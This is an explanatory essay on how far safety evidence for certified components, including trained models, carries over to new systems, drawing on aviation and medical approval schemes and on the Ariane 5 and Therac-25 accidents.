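# Reusing certified AI components in new projects: which safety evidence carries over

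## What does the approval of a component establish?

Companies that make cars, aircraft and medical devices buy many of their components from other companies. A component may be an operating system, a map display or a braking controller. Increasingly, it is a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developer makes the component, and the integrator builds it into a particular system and is responsible for the result. Before a safety authority will approve the system, somebody has to produce assurance evidence: tests, analyses, reviews and records of how the work was done. Producing this evidence takes a lot of effort, so both companies would like to reuse it for the next car or aircraft.

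The evidence concerns a single component, but safety depends on the whole system and its setting. Nancy Leveson, an engineer with some forty years in the field, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2020 that software only sends signals, and that any harm comes from the machinery it controls. She compared this to firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded mall, where the gun is just as reliable but firing it is no longer safe. Guidance software that was harmless on the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of Ariane 5. Engineers therefore cannot conclude that a system is safe because they examined each part alone and found nothing wrong.

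Leveson lists among the field's misconceptions the idea that a component can be considered safe apart from its system. Taken at full strength, that view would make component approval close to pointless, which goes a little far. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, agree that studying the learned part alone can miss risks that arise between parts, but they still want that study alongside tests of the whole system. Their position seems better. Component tests give an integrator necessary evidence about how the component behaves, although whether that behaviour is safe depends on everything around it.

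An approval therefore establishes that this version of the component behaved acceptably for this use, provided that its surroundings meet certain conditions. A new project can inherit that conditional finding, but not the surroundings themselves.

### Five words for approval

Suppliers describe their components as certified, accepted, qualified, cleared or validated. These terms differ in who has agreed to what, though a buyer could easily mistake them for synonyms.

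In aviation, a product such as an aircraft or an engine is *certified*, while a software library gets no certificate of its own and is instead *accepted*. (The car industry uses *certified* more loosely, and private assessors there certify single parts against a standard.) The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out the acceptance procedure in an advisory circular, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which it still lists as active. Once the FAA has certified an aircraft or authorized a piece of equipment containing the component, it may write the developer an acceptance letter. The letter gives credit, meaning the agency agrees that the existing evidence fully or partly meets some requirement, so the next project need not repeat that work. It also carries a warning that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project". Jeppesen (2009), a maker of navigation charts,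 announced such a letter for its electronic charts software and said it was only the second the agency had issued.

In flight software engineering, *qualified* usually describes a tool. If developers rely on a program to build or check the flight software, they may have to show that the program can be trusted. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same idea to machine learning in its 2024 concept paper. EASA asks applicants to state how much credit they want from the software and computers on which they trained a model, and to qualify that equipment accordingly. This qualification applies to the training equipment, not to the model.

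The US Food and Drug Administration *clears* a medical device when the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. Clearance is therefore a form of reuse, since the new device relies on the legal status of an old one. It is also the most common official authorization for AI products. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices passed a thousand entries around the start of 2025, and most of them were cleared this way. In each case the agency cleared a product for a stated use, which is much narrower than clearing a model for use anywhere.

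*Validated* causes the most confusion. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) separates verification, or checking whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, or checking whether they built the right system for its purpose. Machine-learning engineers use *validation* more narrowly, for comparing versions of a model during training on a batch of data called the validation set. They keep a separate test set for the final measurement. A supplier who calls a model validated may mean either kind of validation. People have applied the word to AI components of every kind, and they need no authority's approval to do so.

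Certification of aircraft with trained models on board is much less advanced, and the aviation industry is mostly still preparing for certified AI components. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) judges the existing software standards insufficient because engineers derive ordinary flight software from written requirements but derive a model from data. An acceptance letter under the 2004 circular would have the same problem, because it gives credit against one of those standards. EASA's concept paper described the first approvals as still to come. A dedicated standard, ED-324, is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, the page of the EUROCAE working group that is drafting it. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving toward requirements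 specific to each domain.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Whatever an approval is called, engineers set out the reasoning behind it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard description of such a case as a "set of auditable claims, arguments, and evidence". The claims are what the engineers want the authority to believe, and the arguments explain why the evidence bears on them. The whole case rests on assumptions, which get much less attention.

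For example, the company Daedalean built a landing aid for small aircraft, which EASA used as a worked case. A camera on the nose films the ground ahead. A neural network finds the runway in each image and works out its geometry, and ordinary software uses the result to show the pilot on a cockpit display whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. One claim in the safety case would be that the network locates runways accurately enough. The evidence would include its error on test images, including images of runways that were not in its training data.

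That evidence counts only if the images come from the same sort of camera, in the same position, over the same region of the world and in the conditions for which the developer collected data. It also depends on the hardware. Developers train a network on large computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's own processor, so a measurement made before the conversion is of little use if the converted network behaves differently. Other components also affect whether the evidence applies. In Daedalean's design, a conventional filter smooths the network's frame-by-frame estimates so that the system can tolerate an occasional bad frame. An integrator who left out the filter would have a worse system, even with the same network.

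The last two kinds of assumption concern the users and the intended function. Daedalean's users are pilots flying by eye in daylight, who can see the real runway through the window, and the system's function is to inform them. EASA judged that the system could contribute to failures as severe as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, and added that linking it to the autopilot would mean considering even more severe failures. That link could be added without changing the network.

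For a trained model there is one assumption about inputs that a list of permitted conditions can easily miss. Engineers call the stated range of conditions in which a model should work its operational design domain, or ODD. How often each situation comes up in actual use is a separate matter, the operating profile. Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's error rate in a way that makes the dependence plain:

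error rate = Σₓ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Oₚ(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The bracket is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. Oₚ(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, which is a property of the environment rather than the network.

Suppose a model that recognises stop signs errs on one clear image in a thousand and on one foggy image in twenty. In a city with fog 2 per cent of the time, its overall error rate is about 0.2 per cent. In a city with fog 30 per cent of the time, it is about 1.6 per cent, eight times as high. The model is the same in both cities, and fog is within its ODD. An integrator in the second city would still be wrong to rely on the 0.2 per cent that a developer accurately reported from the first.

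### Hidden assumptions

An assumption of use is a condition on the surrounding system or environment that must hold for the evidence to apply. If the integrator knows about the assumption, they can check it. The assumption is hidden if nobody tells the integrator about it or the integrator cannot readily find it.

Sometimes a component depends on a condition that its developers have not noticed. A National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Its developers could not have warned buyers about this because they did not know. The committee concluded that the validity of a learned component depends on whether its training data vary in all the important ways that unfamiliar cases later will, and that no one can check this before deployment.

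In other cases engineers agree on the condition and write it down, but it then gets lost in the paperwork. The FAA wants every assumption behind an acceptance on record, but its letter typically just cites the developer's summary of the finished work. This is sensible if the next integrator reads that summary closely, but people may not read such long documents closely. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a safety case for airport surface surveillance that was already 200 pages long in preliminary form.

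A developer may also withhold information because it is proprietary. The FAA allows for this by letting developers place source code or design descriptions in escrow, where the authority can inspect them and the buyer has some access without receiving a copy. The developer must still disclose the assumptions it knows about, but the buyer is less likely to spot one that the developer missed. Outside such formal schemes, buyers probably get even less information. In *The limits of safe code reuse*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Messer (2019) defended reuse on condition that the buyer has a precise and complete specification, including preconditions, but conceded that this is not usually available.

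Some conditions hold in the first system only by luck. For example, a component may read a value that another program writes, on a computer that always happens to run the writing program first. No test on that computer will fail because of the order, and nobody has reason to record the order as a requirement. A new processor may reverse the order. This is one reason the FAA requires the integrator to analyze timing and the data that components exchange on the new system.

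Careful reading will reveal a buried assumption, and a purchase contract or a regulator can make the developer disclose one it is withholding. But if nobody ever knew about a condition, someone has to discover it by trying the component in its new surroundings, preferably before an accident reveals it.

### Kinds of reuse

The number of assumptions affected depends on what the new project changes. EASA distinguishes four changes to the use of an approved model and treats retraining separately.

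| What changes | Example | EASA's term |
|---|---|---|
| The place | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Change of installation |
| The function | A model that detects aircraft must now detect drones | Change of application |
| The hardware | The same model runs on a different onboard computer | Change of inference platform |
| The development tools | The developer updates the model with a newer version of the training software | Change of development environment |
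| The model, by retraining | The developer trains an existing model further, for a related task | Transfer learning |

Using a model in a new place can invalidate the safety evidence even if the model is unchanged, because its inputs are new. New hardware leaves the inputs the same but may change the model's arithmetic or timing. Even after a routine change of development tools, retraining on the same data may produce a slightly different model.

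When developers retrain an approved network, they usually freeze the early layers, which detect edges and colours, and train the later layers on new examples. The result is a different model from the one that was approved, though sales literature may not make this clear.

Real projects often combine these changes. An operator who takes a landing aid to another country may also mount it on a different aircraft with a newer computer. Sivakumar and colleagues cite the rule that engineers must assure a system's safety again whenever its operating context changes. The rule doesn't specify how much of the old evidence engineers can reuse in the new argument, and most of the cost depends on that.

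Suppose a company has trained a camera model, much like Daedalean's, to find the runway during an approach, and a regulator has approved it for landings at airport A. An operator now wants to use the unchanged model at airport B, on the same type of aircraft, with the same camera and onboard computer. This looks about as easy as reuse gets. The developer has extensive evidence from the first approval. Which of it still counts at airport B, and which must be produced again?

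## Why did software that worked on Ariane 4 destroy Ariane 5?

In the 1990s, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, were building a new rocket, Ariane 5, and gave it almost the same inertial reference system that had worked well on Ariane 4. This unit has gyros, accelerometers and its own computer, which works out which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. On 4 June 1996, it caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 and the four Cluster satellites on board, about forty seconds into the launch sequence.

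The two agencies appointed an independent inquiry board, which finished in just over five weeks. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, by the board's chairman (Lions, 1996), describes the technical sequence that led to the failure. Searchers had recovered both inertial units near the launch pad, investigators had read out their memory, and a simulation had reproduced the failure. Hardly anyone has disputed the sequence since, and later arguments have been about what lesson to draw from it.

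### The flight

Before launch, an inertial unit has to determine its orientation. An alignment program does this by using gravity to find the vertical and the Earth's rotation to find north. The program assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 5 it kept running for about forty seconds of flight.

The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. It calculated this value as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About thirty seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large to convert.

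The processor then raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction. The code around the conversion did not handle the exception, so the unit followed a general rule in its specification, which was to report a failure, store a record of it and shut down its processor. This happened about ten seconds before the alignment program was due to stop.

Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The standby unit stopped first, 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. Some of the data it received from the active unit was diagnostic, but it processed this as flight data. It then swivelled the nozzles of the two boosters, and slightly later that of the main engine, to correct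 a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

### Choices that made sense on Ariane 4

The alignment program kept running into flight because Ariane 4's designers wanted controllers to be able to restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and at five seconds other events began that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, a normal alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might close first. The designers therefore kept alignment running for fifty seconds after flight mode began, the time the ground equipment needed to resume full control. Controllers used this feature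 once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share common software. The Board presumed they thought "it was not wise to make changes in software which worked well". This view is reasonable, since any change can introduce errors and force engineers to repeat tests.

The engineers also had a reason to leave the conversion unprotected. Protecting a conversion requires extra instructions to handle values that don't fit, and these take processor time. The project had set a maximum load of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. Engineers examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had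 a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, judged that the decision was correct when the engineers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed. The Board was slightly more critical. It found that nobody had analysed or fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off, and it saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. Still, the engineers' conclusion was true of Ariane 4. Its trajectory keeps the value safely below the limit for the first forty seconds, so its flight record, however long, provided no evidence about larger values.

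Shutting down the processor makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the other unit can take over. But a software design error is present in both units. Both were still working when they shut down because of a number that served no purpose in flight. Lions traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures, and pointed out that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

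### Where someone could have noticed

To find the problem on paper, an engineer needed to compare the largest horizontal bias the software could accept with the largest that Ariane 5 would produce. The project's documents made this comparison very unlikely.

The inertial unit's specification did not mention any limits on its use arising from the supplier's implementation. The Board wanted such a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed that one would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The source code also contained no reference to a justification for leaving three variables unprotected. The partners had agreed on the assumption behind that decision, but the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this.

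The second number was missing because the partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. This also left a gap in the testing. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to impose. That evidence was sound, and the Board found that noise and vibration had nothing to do with the failure. But nobody tested the unit against Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A ground test could have done this by feeding in simulated accelerometer signals and using a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

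Tests of the whole rocket were another chance to catch the fault. The industrial architect, the company responsible for the overall system, ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the main computer's commands steered a simulated rocket and the resulting motion determined the computer's next inputs. The original plan was to include the real inertial units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 the project team decided to use software models of the units instead.

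The project gave four reasons for the change:

- The units should count as fully qualified by the tests on the equipment itself.
- The electronics that generated the artificial signals could not match the precision that the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate the units' failures only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation facility in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

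The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to test the real units within the system. The first reason looks the weakest in hindsight, because the equipment tests that were taken to show the unit was fit for Ariane 5 did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board's rule was that engineers may replace a real part with a simulator only after carefully checking that earlier tests covered everything the replacement leaves untested.

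Reviewers also missed the problem, though they dealt successfully with thousands of others. They did not fully analyse the software's limits or realise what might happen if alignment continued in flight. The Board recommended that future reviewers consider the substance of an argument, rather than just check that someone had done a verification.

### The argument over the lesson

Nuseibeh collected different interpretations of the report's findings: a programming error, a design error, poor requirements analysis, inadequate testing and bad management. A colleague of his remarked that all of these interpretations came from researchers, and that practitioners were much less enthusiastic about accepting the blame.

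Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the way the module had been specified for reuse. Meyer had designed the programming language Eiffel, which lets programmers attach a contract to a piece of code, stating what the code assumes and what it guarantees. They proposed that the conversion routine should have opened with the condition *horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias*, and thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash, for three reasons. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the condition, the checks could have stayed on during flight, and, most importantly, a quality team would have checked that every use of the routine met the condition.

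The first two reasons do not fit the Board's findings very well. Automatic checks during testing would have found nothing, because no test put the real unit through Ariane 5's trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the checks would have stayed on in flight, given the limits on processor time. Even if they had, a violated condition would have raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception. Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that the fatal exception crashed the software because nobody had written code to catch it. They left out the Board's finding that the shutdown was deliberate and that the supplier had followed its instructions.

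Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, discussed at length whether the quality team would have caught the error. He had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, and he thought a review would have caught it only if programmers had written the condition correctly. In his view, reviewers would also have needed the right expertise and knowledge of the trajectory, and they would have had to read the code rather than other documents and pick out this condition from a great many others.

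Garlington doubted that programmers would have written the condition at all, since they considered an overflow improbable. This seems to me his weaker point, because the engineers had already listed the horizontal bias among the seven variables at risk. He was on firmer ground in saying that they might have written it wrongly. The condition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed has no lower limit, so it would admit a large negative number that also fails to fit. It also leaves the value of the maximum open. If the routine multiplies the horizontal bias by some scale factor *k* before storing it, the condition would have to be roughly:

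−32,768 ≤ *k* × horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

Garlington also complained that the routine in *Put it in the contract* (1997) converted one integer into another, when the real one started from a floating-point number. The criticism is fair for the online version, but the printed version has the right type.

Garlington's best objection is about the trajectory data. Even with a perfect contract, a reviewer at the supplier would have had no trajectory data to compare it with. A reviewer at the prime contractor might have had the data, but the prime contractor had helped decide to leave it out of the specification, so its staff were probably not inclined to question that decision. Garlington argued that an integrated test would have revealed the fault without any contract or any change to the code.

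Still, he was too dismissive, because the Board thought that a written statement of the unit's limits would have helped, and a contract is one way to write one. Jézéquel later put a collection of comments on the article online. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the programming language used for the unit's software, thought the case for clear interfaces reasonable but the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Another engineer, Wes Groleau, thought that contracts "might have" prevented the failure, rather than "probably would have", which seems about right. Jézéquel conceded in the same collection that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but he did consider it necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new context.

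Gérard Le Lann of INRIA, the French computing research institute, offered a third view. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) argued that the programmers had made no mistake that mattered. The rocket would have failed in the same way if engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, with the same limited space for the result. The range of the horizontal bias depends on how the rocket flies, which a programmer cannot be expected to guess, so the people responsible for the whole system had to supply it. He also criticised the use of two identical units, because a design fault that stops one copy will stop all of them, however many there are.

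In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann reduced the accident to a single root cause: nobody had specified that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. He thought only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known this. The title refers to an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, for which the software would have been appropriate.

Much of this agrees with the Board's findings, especially on the missing trajectory data. However, Le Lann wrote that the horizontal bias was sent to the main computer and determined the nozzle commands, whereas the Board described it as an internal result of the alignment program and attributed the nozzle movement to diagnostic data. His single root cause is also doubtful. The Board reported that engineers kept the alignment function for commonality, which sounds more like a decision than an oversight,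 and a better list of requirements might not have changed their minds. He also accused the Board of looking almost exclusively at software, although it recommended putting trajectory data into specifications, testing the complete system and improving cooperation between the companies.

Testing the real unit on Ariane 5's trajectory is the remedy with the strongest evidence. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure. Such a test can also reveal the problem even if nobody has thought of the horizontal bias beforehand, whereas a contract covers only the conditions its writers anticipated.

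### What changed afterwards

The agencies accepted all the Board's recommendations. On the next two flights, the alignment program no longer ran after lift-off. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) also promised that equipment suppliers would report how their units behaved, both normally and when they failed. The people responsible for the rocket would tell suppliers how it would use those units in flight, so the same people would see both of the missing numbers.

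The plan had more than forty actions. According to de Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5* (1997), the programme had previously treated each piece of equipment as a single item, so the software inside it got less scrutiny and appeared only in the functional specification. Under the plan, the industrial architect formally became the "Software Architect" and joined the reviews of every component that contained software. For existing software, the plan required engineers to record all the limits on the flight conditions it could handle.

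These measures did not prevent all errors involving values that suit most missions but not every one. On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 flew off course from the first seconds. Arianespace (2018), the launch company, reported that the inertial units needed an alignment angle of 70 degrees for this mission, but the specification contained the wrong value. Most missions to the same type of orbit use 90 degrees. The standard checks missed the error, and the rocket left two satellites in an orbit tilted at 20 degrees instead of 3. Both satellites were healthy and could correct their orbits with their own engines. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* called for better end-to-end checks, particularly of the few parameters that the simulator test before each launch did not verify.

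## What did the Therac-25 take from earlier machines, and what did it leave out?

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Part of its software came from an older machine, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its hardware stopped the beam when the software went wrong, so the fault never injured anyone. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25, although operators typed the same sort of input on both machines. Ariane 5, by contrast, failed because the new rocket produced values that the old one never had.

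Nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and government records. They had little direct information about how the manufacturer developed its software, so they had to infer much of the development process.

### Three machines

In the early 1970s, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR began building medical accelerators together. These machines fire electrons at shallow tumours, or convert the electrons into X-rays to reach deeper ones. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 could produce X-rays or electron beams. Each was an older CGR machine with a minicomputer added for convenience. The older machines could work without a computer, and the companies kept those machines' hardware interlocks, devices that stop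 a machine from operating in an unsafe state.

AECL planned the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and keeping its structure and some of its subroutines. The Therac-6 had no electron mode, so AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the borrowed Therac-20 routines, and he told a customer that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs had developed independently from a common base.

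The Therac-20 used independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, because the computer could do the monitoring.

The software therefore became responsible for the turntable, which moves equipment into the path of the beam. For electron treatment, the turntable brings in magnets that spread a fairly weak beam. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current. The beam strikes a target to produce X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that absorbs much of the radiation. In a third position, a mirror and an ordinary light show the operator where the beam will fall, and the beam should stay off. The main danger is a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, the same computer moved the turntable and checked its position.

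### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner give these estimates for the accidents:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
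| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; patient died from the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Patient died from the overdose after three weeks |
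| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient died in April from complications of the overdose |

Investigators traced the Tyler accidents to one software fault and the second Yakima accident to another. They never established what caused the other three, though an FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident.

### The data-entry race at Tyler

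The Tyler operator was preparing an electron treatment when she noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e". She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The computer reported that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the dose was so high that it had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine often paused harmlessly, so she pressed the key to proceed and the beam struck the patient again.

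The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the order in which different parts of the program happened to run. Several tasks took turns on the computer and shared variables without proper synchronization. The error developed as follows:

1. The keyboard task stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a variable of two bytes. One task used the first byte to position the turntable, and a routine called Datent used the second to choose the beam settings.
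2. Datent loaded the X-ray settings and started to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. A timing routine ran several times during this wait and should have looked for edits each time. It looked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first run.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The turntable task followed the new value, but Datent kept the X-ray settings.
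5. Datent then checked whether the operator had finished. The variable it used showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, so the treatment went ahead.

The patient received a concentrated electron beam at a very high current. No other part of the software compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the error occurred only if she edited quickly. He needed practice before he could reproduce it himself. The error probably became more likely as operators gained experience and edited faster.

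### The counter at Yakima

In the second Yakima accident, the operator used the light to check the patient's position and then gave the "set" command to move the turntable back for treatment. While the machine waited for this command, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. The software checked the turntable's position only when Class3 was not zero.

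Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brought it back to zero:

255 + 1 = 256 ≡ 0 (mod 256)

The software therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the command at exactly that moment, the beam came on at full energy while the turntable was still in the light position. AECL fixed this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of incrementing it.

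Class3 overflowed routinely on the Therac-25, unlike the value on Ariane 5, which had not overflowed before. The overflow was usually harmless because it mattered only if the operator pressed the key at that instant. Leveson and Turner do not trace this fault to an older machine, so it is evidence about missing protection rather than reuse.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the university's Therac-20 had the same problem. The university used the machine for teaching, and whenever a new class arrived, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Then this would stop for months. Borger found that the students were editing the settings in unusual ways, that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and that the software fault was the same one as at Tyler.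 The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

A simple formula shows why a record without injuries revealed so little:

rate of injuries = rate of dangerous software errors × probability that other protections fail

On the Therac-20, hardware interlocks kept the chance that a software error would injure a patient close to zero. The injury rate would therefore have been close to zero whether the software failed once a decade or three times a week. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the machine with its interlocks was safe, but could not conclude much about the software alone, which AECL reused in the Therac-25. There, the chance that one of these errors would injure a patient was close to one.

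AECL does not appear to have knowingly relied on the Therac-20's record. There is no sign that it made a formal argument from that record, and its quality assurance manager did not even know that the machines shared routines. A company that doesn't know where its code came from cannot ask what protections the earlier machine provided. The Therac-20's blown fuses were a useful warning, but they seemed to be a minor hardware problem until Borger looked into them.

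The routines relied on a hidden assumption that something outside the software would stop the beam if the beam settings and the turntable did not match. A specification of permitted inputs would not have revealed this, since every key the operator pressed was legitimate. AECL needed a list of the old machine's protections and the errors each one caught.

Leveson and Turner think the particular coding errors matter less than a design in which one software error could kill someone, because there will always be another error. The second Yakima accident supports their view. AECL had planned hardware and software changes after Tyler but had not yet installed them. An AECL manager said these changes would have prevented the accident, even though nobody knew about the counter when AECL planned them. In September 1985, an independent consultant had recommended a separate device to check the turntable's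 position. AECL finally agreed in 1987 to add one, along with a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

### Why the safety analysis did not help

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, which works backwards from a dangerous event through its possible causes and combines their probabilities. The tree included a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. AECL did not justify either figure in its report.

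The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out. They pointed out, correctly, that software doesn't wear out, and they attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or random disturbances. When either of two rare events can cause a third, the probabilities roughly add:

P(wrong mode) ≈ P(hardware causes it) + P(software causes it)

The analysis in effect set the last term to zero. Its result would have been the same however many errors the program contained.

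AECL's later claim that it had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer did more direct harm. AECL made the claim after modifying the turntable's switches. It suspected that a faulty switch had caused the Hamilton accident, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of this claim. AECL told them that an overdose was impossible.

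After the accidents, AECL included software in its analysis, but it assigned the same hourly failure rate to every kind of software error. It based that rate on the past performance of the Therac-25's software, which is odd because that software had contributed to the accidents. A consultant's inspection of the code was more useful. The inspection could not establish much confidence in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both.

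Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995) describes the underlying mistake as confusing reliability with safety. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so it was very reliable, and AECL took this to mean that it was safe.

### What has changed since

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, thought most of these problems remained thirty years later. She acknowledged that computers now commonly keep detailed records of what they do, which the Therac-25 had too little memory for. But engineers may collect so much data that they notice a problem only after a serious event. She also praised the FDA's original response to the accidents but called its later follow-through weak.

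In her view, companies still replaced hardware protections with software and still believed that heavily used software must be safe in a new system. She also criticised standards for focusing on whether programmers had implemented the requirements correctly, since most software-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that they did involve coding errors.

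Leveson was especially critical of calculated risks. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used such a calculation to persuade managers that the accident could not happen. But she was looking only at accidents, so we don't know how often similar calculations are right. She preferred the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had since lost none of the submarines in the programme, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rule about probabilities.

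### When operating history counts

Some standards let engineers use operating history as evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, has a route called "proven in use". According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), this route is for equipment that users know well but nobody has assessed under the standard, and the end user remains responsible for the whole system. The car standard ISO 26262 has its own version. In aviation, Ferrell and Ferrell found in the *Software Service History Handbook* (2002) that the idea was simple in theory but extremely problematic in practice, because people disagreed about how to measure past performance and whether it was relevant.

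Even under ideal conditions, the argument needs a lot of data. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, engineers need this probability to be 5 per cent or less, so:

T ≥ 3/λ

The lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, SIL 1, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this from operating history requires 300,000 hours without a failure. SIL 2 is ten times as strict and requires 3 million hours. Ladkin (2013) uses the same totals in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, but wrongly gives them as the requirement for 90 per cent confidence.

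If the record captures only a fraction *d* of dangerous failures, the requirement becomes:

T ≥ 3/(*d*λ)

If a record captures only one failure in ten, it takes ten times as many operating hours to provide the same evidence. If it captures none, as was the case with the record of Therac-20 injuries, no amount of operating history is enough.

The hours must also belong to the same version of the software. Ladkin imagines a supplier who fixes a fault in a temperature sensor's program and wants to count the old version's half a million hours of operation towards the new one. He thinks the supplier has to start counting again, because the old version has failed and the new one has no history. The supplier can still use other evidence, such as a formal proof about the parts that did not change. The Therac-20's history would not have met this condition, because AECL had put borrowed routines into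 a different program.

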